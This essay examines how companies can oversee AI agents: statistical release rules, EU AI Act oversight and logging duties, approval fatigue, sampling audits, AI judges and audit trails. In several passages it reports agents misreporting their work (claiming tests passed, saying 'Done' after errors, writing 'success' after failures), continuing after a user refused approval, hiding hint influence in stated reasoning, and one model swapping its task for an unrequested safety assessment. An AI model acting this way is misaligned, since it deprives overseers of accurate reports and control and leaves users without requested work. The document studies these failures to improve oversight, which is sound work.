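A company that releases some answers without review needs evidence about those particular answers. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a way to limit the error rate among them, with a known chance that the rate exceeds the limit.

In one workflow, an AI model answers a question, and another scores the answer from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections. The answering model can then try again, up to ten times. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches that score. If none does, an expert takes over the task.

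To choose a rule, the company first runs the workflow on pilot tasks, with a randomly chosen score requirement for each one. Experts judge whether the first answer that meets the requirement is right or wrong. For each possible rule, a statistical test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were at the company's limit. The method requires stronger evidence when it compares many rules, because a bad rule might look good by luck. Among the rules that pass the test, it picks the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, experts keep all the work.

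With a limit of 5% and a permitted failure chance of 10%, the method has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule whose true error rate among released answers is above 5%. This guarantee holds even if the AI scores are poor, in which case fewer rules pass.

The experts must mark the answers that the rule would release, because other answers can have a very different error rate. On a set of hard questions with a required score of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed at the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first passed on a later attempt. A company that marked only first attempts would underestimate the error rate under a rule that allowed ten attempts. Changing the required score also changes which answer the workflow releases, so marks collected at one score generally can't be reused for another.

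Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with the 5% limit. After 1,000 evaluations, the chosen rules released 2.50% of answers on average, because no rule passed in 27 of 30 trials, so experts kept every answer in those trials. After 5,000, they released 24.17%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on repeated high scores did worse. Requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 released 76.9% of answers, but 5.72% of those were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores released only 1.3%.

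Five thousand evaluations is a lot of work to be able to release a quarter of the answers. If marking an answer took as long as answering the question, the company would need to process about 20,700 more tasks before it saved any expert time. The number of evaluations needed also rises steeply when a rule's error rate is close to the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, the method needed 600 evaluations for a workflow with a 5% error rate and 16,300 for one with a 9% error rate.

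The guarantee assumes that later tasks resemble the pilot tasks and that neither model changes, so a routine upgrade would void it. It also depends on correct marks. In the test, the marks came from a benchmark's answer key and an automatic grader, which the researchers corrected with AI help, rather than from experts reviewing each answer. The guarantee limits how many answers are wrong, not how much money they lose. A rule could meet a 5% limit and still lose a lot of money if its errors fell on the largest refunds, which is a good reason to have a person review those anyway.

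### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. Ordinary refund and coding agents would probably fall outside this class.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,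 authority and support.

Article 14 therefore requires that people can step in, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

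None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July without changing Article 14. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for use by public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

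### Whether a required sign-off becomes a formality

A company could satisfy an approval rule on paper by having an employee click "approve" on every output. In the cost formula, this employee accepts all the bad work along with the good, so the company pays for the check and prevents no losses.

Asking users to approve a coding agent's actions can fail because there are too many requests or because the requests contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request hadn't told the user enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human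 Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command, the least informative kind of request.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One person in the study refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that the usual alternative to constant requests is an AI reviewer that the user may have little or no control over.

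This evidence supports the objection when requests are frequent and uninformative, but it doesn't show that every sign-off is useless. The 290 reports leave out approvals that prevented a mistake, so they can't show how often approval works. A loan officer who decides 20 cases a day with the full file open has more time and information for each decision than a programmer facing hundreds of commands. Amazon's disputed rule that senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes could have been a useful check or a formality, depending on how many changes each engineer had to read.

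Article 14 calls for effective oversight by people who can override the system, which requires more than a signature. Its weakest part is the requirement that they be aware of automation bias, because reviewers can be fully aware of the bias and still miss errors. Similarly, Lijo's AI reviewer noted that the error rate was unverified but didn't check anything.

Companies can make sign-offs more meaningful by asking for fewer of them and by showing reviewers an action's effect and whether anyone can undo it, instead of the raw command. They also need to make sure that a refusal stops the action. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the agent.

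A company can also look for signs that its reviewers approve everything. Suppose the airline's agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, and an employee rejects 5 out of 1,000. About 100 of those refunds were bad, so the employee caught at most 5% of them. This calculation requires a sound estimate of the agent's error rate, which the airline can't get from the employee's approvals.

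## What can a sample of an agent's work show?

A company can estimate its agent's error rate by carefully checking a random sample of the agent's outputs. A few dozen checks can rule out a high error rate, but showing that the rate is very low takes hundreds or thousands. The estimate applies only to the kind of work and the version of the agent that the company sampled.

### Sixty outputs without an error

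Suppose the airline picks k refunds at random, checks them all and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's true error rate is q, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − q)ᵏ. An agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong would get 60 random refunds right only about 0.2% of the time, so the airline can dismiss an error rate of 10% after a clean sample of that size. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is 4.6%, and at 1% it is 55%.

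By convention, statisticians dismiss any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper limit. Setting (1 − q)ᵏ equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication and might conclude too much from its absence.

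| Outputs checked, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The fourth row comes from Lijo's example, in which checking costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.85%. To show that an agent has reached that point, a company would need 352 drafts in a row without a mistake. Many agents with error rates below 0.85% would fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce 352 clean drafts only 17% of the time, so the company might keep paying for checks it no longer needs.

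Auditors use the same arithmetic. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, gives the example of an auditor who tests whether staff followed a required procedure and can tolerate a failure rate of 5%. If none of 60 sampled items fails, the auditor may accept that the true rate is probably below 5%. If two or more fail, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too great. The standard leaves the case of one failure to the auditor's judgement. For one error in 60, the equivalent formula gives an upper limit of 7.7%.

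The total number of cases a sample is drawn from hardly matters unless it is very small. A random sample of 60 refunds supports the same conclusion whether it comes from 5,000 refunds or two million.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have long used samples to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. In the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a plan consists of the number of items to inspect, n, and the largest number of defective items in the sample that still allows the batch to pass, c. The chance of wrong acceptance, where a bad batch passes, is called the consumer's risk, and the chance of wrong rejection, where a good batch fails, is called the producer's risk.

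The auditor's 60 clean items correspond to a sampling plan with n = 60 and c = 0. This plan protects the consumer well but has a high risk of rejecting a good producer's work, as a comparison with two larger plans shows.

| Plan | Chance that a batch with 5% defects passes | Chance that a batch with 1% defects fails |
|---|---|---|
| n = 60, c = 0 | 4.6% | 45% |
| n = 93, c = 1 | 5.0% | 24% |
| n = 181, c = 4 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

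The plan with the smallest sample doesn't always take the least staff time. Suppose the airline treats each day's 1,000 refunds as a batch, each check takes five minutes, and staff check the rest of any batch that fails. If the agent's error rate is 1%, checking the rest of failed batches takes about 35 hours a day on average under the first plan and less than three under the third. The third plan's 121 extra checks take only ten hours. Some plans save work by allowing a second sample when the first is inconclusive, according to *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards agency.

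The international standard for such plans is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). A company chooses an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items it considers acceptable, and the standard's tables then give a plan. Switching rules tighten the inspection if quality gets worse and relax it if quality stays good. The 2026 edition also lets a company with a consistently good supplier leave randomly chosen batches uninspected. ISO lists records and administrative procedures among the things companies can inspect this way, so a day's refunds would qualify.

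### How an agent differs from a machine making screws

These calculations assume that each checked item is drawn independently from the work the company cares about, and that the checker is always right. Neither assumption holds well for agents' work.

An agent's errors tend to share causes. An agent that misreads one fare rule will probably get every refund under that rule wrong and the others right. Suppose the airline picks 12 fare rules at random and checks five refunds under each. If the agent handles each rule either always correctly or always wrongly, the last four checks on a rule add no information. The 60 checks then count as only 12, and finding no errors supports an upper limit of 22% on the error rate. When cases in a group are similar but not identical, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per group and r is the correlation between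 their results. If r is 0.5, the 60 checks give as much information as 20 independent ones.

The airline can avoid this problem, at least when estimating a month's error rate, by drawing 60 refunds at random from the whole month rather than taking the first 60 on a Monday morning, many of which may come from the same cancelled flight. But even a random sample from March can't show how the agent will handle a fare rule that the airline introduces in April.

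The count of checks starts again when an agent gets a new model or prompt. ISO intends its method for a series of batches from one production process and requires each process to be treated separately. It makes sense to treat an upgraded agent as a new process, since its errors may have quite different causes. An airline that checks 30 refunds a week and changes its agent every six weeks never has more than 180 checks on any version. Even if those checks find no errors, the airline can't show that the error rate is below 1.7%. Running the old and new versions on the same labelled tasks, as Li recommends, is a better way to measure the change.

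Small samples also miss rare disasters. Suppose one refund in 2,000 has an error that costs the airline $50,000. That averages $25 per refund, more than the $20 it would lose if 10% of refunds went wrong at $200 each. A sample of 60 has only a 3% chance of including such an error, and the airline would need to check about 6,000 refunds for a 95% chance. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and to sample the rest. For an airline, that supports the rule that an employee sees every large refund. That rule doesn't help if the agent can turn a small refund into a large loss, for example by paying it 500 times.

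Finally, checkers make mistakes. Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and it remains even if somebody checks every item. Microsoft's reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. If the airline's reviewers are no better, a sample of 60 refunds that all pass supports an upper limit of about 9%, not 4.9%. Conversely, if reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good refunds, a flawless agent would fail the zero-defect plan 70% of the time. A second person should therefore check each apparent defect before it counts, as well as some of the apparent successes.

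### Sampling by risk or confidence

A company can often learn more from the same number of checks by dividing the work into groups, or strata, and sampling each one. Suppose the agent expresses high confidence in 9,000 refunds and low confidence in 1,000. The airline checks 100 from each group and finds 2 errors in the first and 30 in the second. Pooling the results would overstate the error rate at 16%. Weighting each group by its share of the refunds gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%.

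The agent's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because it is only used to sort the refunds into groups. The estimate comes from random checks within each group. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the estimate is still right on average, but the grouping doesn't improve it.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how a company divides its checks among the groups. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it got 80.5% right. With 200 checks, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every confidence group got the same number of checks, and by 2.5 when the checks were divided in proportion to group size. The model was highly confident in most of its answers, so dividing the checks equally put many of them in small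 groups that hardly affected the total.

Plain random sampling would have been off by about 2.8 points, so sensible grouping needed roughly a fifth fewer checks for the same accuracy. Splitting the checks equally among the groups was worse than not grouping. Choi and colleagues used questions with known answers and no human reviewers, so they didn't test how unreliable checks would affect the results.

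An airline that only wants to find errors should look where it expects them, in the low-confidence group or among refunds that customers disputed. But those cases can't show how common errors are, and they leave out mistakes that the agent made confidently and nobody noticed. If reviewers can handle 200 refunds a week, they might divide their time between 140 that a system has flagged and 60 drawn at random from the rest. The random 60 will turn up fewer errors, but the airline can't learn what its flags miss without them.

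### Adding an AI auditor

A company can have an AI judge check every refund and correct the judge's acceptance rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using error rates from a human-checked sample of the current agent's work. Whether this saves human work is another matter. Choi and colleagues compare the number of human labels needed for a given precision with and without the judge. If p is the base rate, and the judge accepts good work at rate a and bad work at rate b, then

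labels without the judge / labels with it = p(1 − p)J² / [p√(a(1 − a)) + (1 − p)√(b(1 − b))]².

The judge saves labels only if this ratio is above 1. If an agent gets 90% of refunds right and a judge accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, the ratio is 0.46. The airline would then need more than twice as many labels as if it checked refunds at random. The best judge of phone tasks, which accepted 96% of good work and 15% of bad work, would have a ratio of 1.3. Both ratios overstate the judges' usefulness because they assume that verdicts are free and unlimited and that the company knows which outputs are good before choosing which to label.

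Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and found that only 6 of the 56 pairings reduced the number of human labels needed on text questions. None did on a harder set of questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A judge can easily reach high accuracy when most answers are correct, and one that accepted all of GPT-5.5's answers would have been right about 80.5% of the time.

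Prediction-powered inference is safer because it gives a poor judge little weight. But an AI auditor is probably more useful for finding suspicious cases than for estimating how many there are.

### The rejected pile

A sample of only accepted work shows nothing about wrong rejections. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary conference. Three AI reviewers each nominate papers from 1,000 submissions. Human experts read the 200 papers with at least one nomination and accept 120.

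The organisers know that 60% of the nominated papers were good, but not how many good papers the AI reviewers missed. Any number of the other 800 papers could have deserved acceptance, from none to all, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the good papers. Having experts judge more of the nominated papers would not narrow that range.

The overlap between the reviewers' finds helps estimate how many good papers they all missed. Among the good papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. The first reviewer therefore found 6 of the second's 36, or one in six. If the first also found one in six of the papers that the second missed, there were 180 such papers, and all three reviewers missed 150 of them. Reviewers usually find the same easy papers, so the first probably found a smaller share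 of the papers that the second missed, and the true number is probably higher. If so, the three reviewers together found at most 44% of the good papers.

But the assumption could be wrong, for example if the reviewers specialise in different subjects. The only way to estimate the number of missed papers without making assumptions about the reviewers is to have experts read some of the rejected papers. A random sample of 192 of the 800 would give an estimate within 50 of the true number, with 95% confidence. Agreement among the AI reviewers can't replace this expert check, however many reviewers there are, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

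When an agent is good, an airline can learn a lot by checking a small sample of the work its evaluator rejected. In the earlier example, 53% of the work that the evaluator rejected from the better agent was good. By checking 40 pieces of that rejected work, the airline would find that the share was between about 37% and 69%, which is enough to show that its staff are redoing a lot of finished work.

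A sample of payments leaves out customers whose refunds the agent refused and those whose promised refunds it never issued. The PCAOB similarly warns auditors that they can't find missing entries by sampling the entries that exist. To look for sales that a company failed to record, for instance, an auditor might start from shipping documents. The airline should start from customers' requests.

### A few checks on a long report

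Sampling can also mislead within a single document. Suppose a reviewer checks five randomly chosen claims in an agent's report and approves the report if all five are right. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) ask in *More Claims, Less Evidence* how much confidence the approval deserves. If the report contains n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer checks b, the chance of missing every false one is C(n − f, b) / C(n, b), where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n.

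The table assumes that half of all reports contain two false claims and the other half contain none.

| Claims in the report | Chance that a report with two false claims passes | Chance that a report that passed has no false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

If the reviewer is 50% sure that an 80-claim report is sound before the check, five successful checks raise that to 53%. To be 90% sure, the reviewer would need 7 successful checks on a 10-claim report, or 53 on an 80-claim report. An agent could therefore make its reports more likely to pass by adding true statements.

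Checking a sample of claims works worst when few of them are false. If a fifth of the claims in a faulty report are false, a reviewer who checks five claims in an 80-claim report and finds no errors can be only 76% sure that the report is not faulty. The work of an agent that rarely makes mistakes therefore needs a more thorough check if even one false claim would be serious.

Bańka and Chudziak also built artificial reports from claims with known labels, and the results matched the formula closely. This was almost guaranteed, because the simulated reviewer chose claims at random and never misjudged one. Real reviewers can do better than random selection by starting with the claims that support the conclusion. They can also check every claim of certain kinds, such as the references in a report like Deloitte's.

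### What organisations do

Published sampling rates from banks, insurers and AI companies are hard to find. The best-documented sampling is in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US government's food aid for low-income households, where state caseworkers rather than AI agents make the decisions.

eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose*, part of the online code of US federal regulations, requires each state to sample both households that receive benefits and households whose benefits it denied, suspended or ended. One formula in eCFR requires at least 300 reviews of active cases a year in a state with fewer than 12,942 of them. The minimum rises to 1,020 at 60,000 cases and stays there, so a state with a million cases need not review more than a state with 60,000. Federal reviewers check each state's work by repeating some of its reviews, and another formula in eCFR sets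 the minimum for these repeat reviews at 150 to 400 a year.

In these reviews, state auditors go through the file again, re-interview the household and collect new information, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). The results determine the state's payment error rate, the money overpaid and underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more must start paying part of the cost of benefits in October 2027, and some could owe more than a billion dollars a year.

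A random sample measures the error rate but hardly lowers it, since it covers so few cases. To lower it, states can have an experienced employee check selected cases before any money goes out. Chohlas-Wood used the federal review data to simulate three ways of choosing what to check:

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by their chance of an error, and reviewers search the riskiest first. Searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.
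- **AI flags.** A language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. It catches 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are real. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
- **Both.** Reviewers check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search unflagged cases.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both of the first two methods succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method. AI flags alone failed in Massachusetts because no detectable errors were left. Flags can't detect a second job that an applicant never mentions, for example, because nothing in the file reveals it.

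These flags were simulated rather than produced by a real AI tool. The simulation assumes that a flag takes half as long to check as a search and is more likely to lead to a correction, so part of the sevenfold advantage comes from those assumptions. The combined method remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. But when he changed how many errors the AI caught, he kept the share of flags that pointed to real errors at 80%. A tool that raised mostly false alarms would lose much of its advantage. The result is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't show that such a tool works.

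The simulation also shows how random and targeted checks depend on each other. The risk model used years of randomly sampled cases to learn where errors occur. A state that reviewed only the cases its model considered risky would gradually lose the data it needed to correct the model.

In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents screened 15,495 research papers on people working with AI, read the promising ones and extracted results from 420. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of the three steps, and an AI auditor from a different model family checked another 30 at each step. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after a full reading. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers.

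By the 3/k rule, finding no errors in 30 papers is consistent with errors in nearly 10% of all papers, even if the auditor never misses an error. The screening step is harder to judge. The agents rejected about 13,100 papers, so if just 1% of those were eligible, the analysis would have missed 131, compared with the 420 it included. Thirty checks can't reliably detect a rate that low. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as a sanity check and say that larger, independent audits are needed, particularly to count the papers the agents missed.

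### Is a 5% sample a form of control?

*Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article from Insurance Thought Leadership, describes an imaginary insurer whose output grows from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week when it adopts AI. The insurer reviews 10% of them at first and later 5%, and tells everyone that humans check the AI's work. The article argues that the insurer is confusing a sample of decisions with a system for governing them.

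Reviewing a small sample of an agent's work catches few of its errors. If an agent makes 5,000 decisions and 2% are wrong, a 5% sample will contain about five of the 100 bad ones, and reviewers may miss half of those. About 95 or more bad decisions will reach customers. It would be very misleading to describe this arrangement as "a human reviews our AI's decisions."

The insurer now reviews a smaller percentage of the agent's work, but it knows its error rate more precisely, because 5% of 5,000 is 250 reviews and 10% of 1,000 is only 100. But a given error rate now does more harm, because it affects five times as many customers.

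Sampling acts as a control when its results change what the company does. ISO's switching rules, for example, specify in advance which results lead to tighter inspection. The article suggests similar triggers for more review, including a new model, a jump in complaints and a rise in the number of decisions that staff overrule.

When errors share a cause, checking similar cases is less informative, but finding one error can help correct the rest. If one bad refund in the sample leads the airline to a misread fare rule, it can correct every refund under that rule. The agent that overpaid 3% of customers by $200 cost the airline $6,000 a day. If staff check 20 random refunds each day, or 2% of the total, and notice 54% of the errors they see, they will discover the problem after about three and a half days on average. The loss by then is about $21,500, compared with $540,000 if the airline waits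 for a quarterly audit. To recover the money, the airline must find the other customers it overpaid, which it can do only if its records show how the agent calculated each refund.

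## What must an audit trail record, and what can it prove?

An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone work out later what happened and who allowed it. A company can use a good trail to trace a mistake to its source and find other cases with the same fault. The trail rarely proves why a model made a particular choice, or whether the person who approved an action really checked it.

### Tracing one wrong refund

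Suppose an employee at the airline notices that the agent refunded $686 to a customer who was owed $486. The extra $200 was for a seat upgrade, and the airline stopped refunding upgrades on April 1. In its closing note, the agent wrote only that it had applied the fare rules. An investigator needs eight records to reconstruct the decision.

| Record | What it shows here | What the airline can't tell without it |
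|---|---|---|
| Customer's request and agent's instructions | The customer asked for "everything back" | Whether the agent did the wrong task or did the right one badly |
| Model and prompt version | Neither had changed since February | Whether an upgrade caused the error |
| Data retrieved | The agent read the March fare rules | Whether it misread the rules or read outdated ones |
| Tool calls and results | The agent asked for one payment of $686, and the tool accepted | Whether the agent or the tool got the amount wrong |
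| Permissions used | Payments above $500 needed approval | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Change in the payment system | $686 reached the customer's card | Whether the airline lost any money |
| Evaluator's verdict | An AI judge accepted the run after reading the same March rules | Whether the check missed the error or never ran |
| Approver and what they saw | An employee approved a screen showing the amount but not the rules | Whether the employee could have caught the error |

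The error came from a search tool that still returned the March rules, although the agent seemed to have misread a rule. Rewriting the agent's prompt wouldn't have helped. The judge had no way to catch the error, and the employee had little chance of catching it.

The airline can also use the record of retrieved data to find which other customers to check. If 60 of a day's 1,000 refunds relied on the March rules, staff can recheck those in five hours, at five minutes each. Without the record, they would have to recheck all 1,000, which would take 83 hours.

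In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much some of these records help to locate a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked an AI investigator to name the step at which failure became inevitable. With full records, it chose the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the inputs that the agents had received at each step, and to 17% when the description of the system's set-up was also missing. The traces have no field for a person's approval, so the study doesn't show how much a record of approval helps.

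### The agent's account, the tool log and the state of the system

How much trust each record deserves depends on who or what wrote it. The agent's own account includes its closing message, its progress notes and any reasoning it writes down. The tool log contains the calls and replies that the surrounding software saves as the agent works. The independent state is what a system outside the agent's control, such as the payment system, contains afterwards.

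An agent can write the same closing message whether or not a refund went through, so the message can't prove that a tool call happened or that money moved. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the code to the wrong repository and reported "Done". It corrected the mistake only after the user questioned the report.

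*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* found less misreporting in a 2026 comparison of 14 coding-agent configurations, each run 18 times on small projects. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did. The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, including a wrong number or an overconfident explanation, and real sessions are longer and messier.

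A tool log is better evidence, but it shows only that the agent made a call and what reply it got. The payment tool may reply "accepted" an hour before the bank rejects the transfer. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, notes that a completed log entry doesn't show that the files ended up as intended. In 13 of its 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, the modified agent made at least one claim that the logs, state or output contradicted.

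The system's state shows whether the money moved, but not why it moved or whether the airline owed it. Investigators also have to match the state to the right action. One agent that Yang and colleagues studied reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version of the software.

A database entry written by an agent is still the agent's own account, not independent evidence. In the AppWorld runs that Advani analysed, the agents wrote "success" into a database after most of their failures. A log that the agent can edit isn't independent either, so a company should keep its logs where the agent can't change them. Jarmak recommends using an agent's report only to mark work as ready for checking, and requiring independent evidence to mark it as complete.

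### Stated reasoning and actual reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out what decided the answer, so it may be an incomplete record of why an agent did something.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 models whose developers publish the model files. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced, and an AI judge checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

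Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged the stolen key 79% of the time, the professor 54%, and the hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36%.

These rates are rough. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. An earlier study that Young cites found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 (compared with 75% for DeepSeek-R1 in Young's study), but its hints were less explicit.

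A cruder keyword count found that about 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. An airline that saves only the agent's message to the customer would therefore lose most of these clues.

An agent's written reasoning may be a more reliable record on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The written reasoning for a refund that takes several calculations may therefore be more faithful than that for a multiple-choice question, but Young didn't test this.

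Reasoning can also mislead someone who doesn't have the original request. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which Claude replaced its assigned task with a safety assessment and its reasoning looked responsible. A reader couldn't have noticed the change without seeing the instruction. An investigator should treat stated reasoning as a lead to check. If the agent wrote that it relied on the March rules, the log of retrieved data can confirm that it at least opened them.

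### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a complete trace, it's hard to say where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the best-known test of this, Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures. The task is to find the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The best AI methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

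Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on parts of the same benchmark. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to find the faulty step from a language model's internal signals. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark of 1,140 failures, which has the longest traces.

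| Failed runs | Average steps | Investigator | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short traces | 9 | GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% |
| Who&When, short traces | 9 | Trained program (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% |
| Who&When, long traces | 29 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 39.3% |
| Who&When, long traces | 29 | Trained program (Jin and colleagues) | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | Best of six methods | 24.1% |

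The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report imply only 28 long traces, so the true rate behind the 39.3% could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The LongRCA result comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model. With Kimi K3, the same method reached 31.5% on a selection of 200 traces.

The trained program also scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro, but the errors in that benchmark are artificial and the program had trained on similar examples. Its results on natural failures are a better guide to what a company should expect.

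People also struggle with this task. The LongRCA annotators were all graduate students in computer science. When two of them independently labelled the same failure, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. If each failure has exactly one right step, at most one annotator in a disagreeing pair can be right, so the annotators were right at most about 70% of the time on average. Engineers who know their own system might do better.

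The benchmarks may also be easier than real investigations, because their makers remove disputed cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 110 coding failures and excluded the 24 in which no two of them chose the same step.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as the cause, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should treat it as real ambiguity instead of noise. In the airline's case, the failing step under the definition used for Who&When is the one that retrieved the March rules. Chen and colleagues instead blame the last point at which the system could still have recovered. If the AI judge was supposed to confirm that the rules were current, that point is the judge's acceptance. The airline needs to fix the search tool either way, but the definition matters a great deal if it wants to assign blame.

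Irrelevant detail in longer records makes the error harder to find. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering it out raised the best method's accuracy by 8.1 points, to 50.0%. Since missing inputs also lower accuracy, a company should save the full trace and let investigators filter a copy.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that it controls, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

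Article 12 doesn't list most of the records in the airline's table. It specifies what the log must include only for remote biometric identification: the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A hiring system could therefore meet the general requirement without saving what its human reviewer saw.

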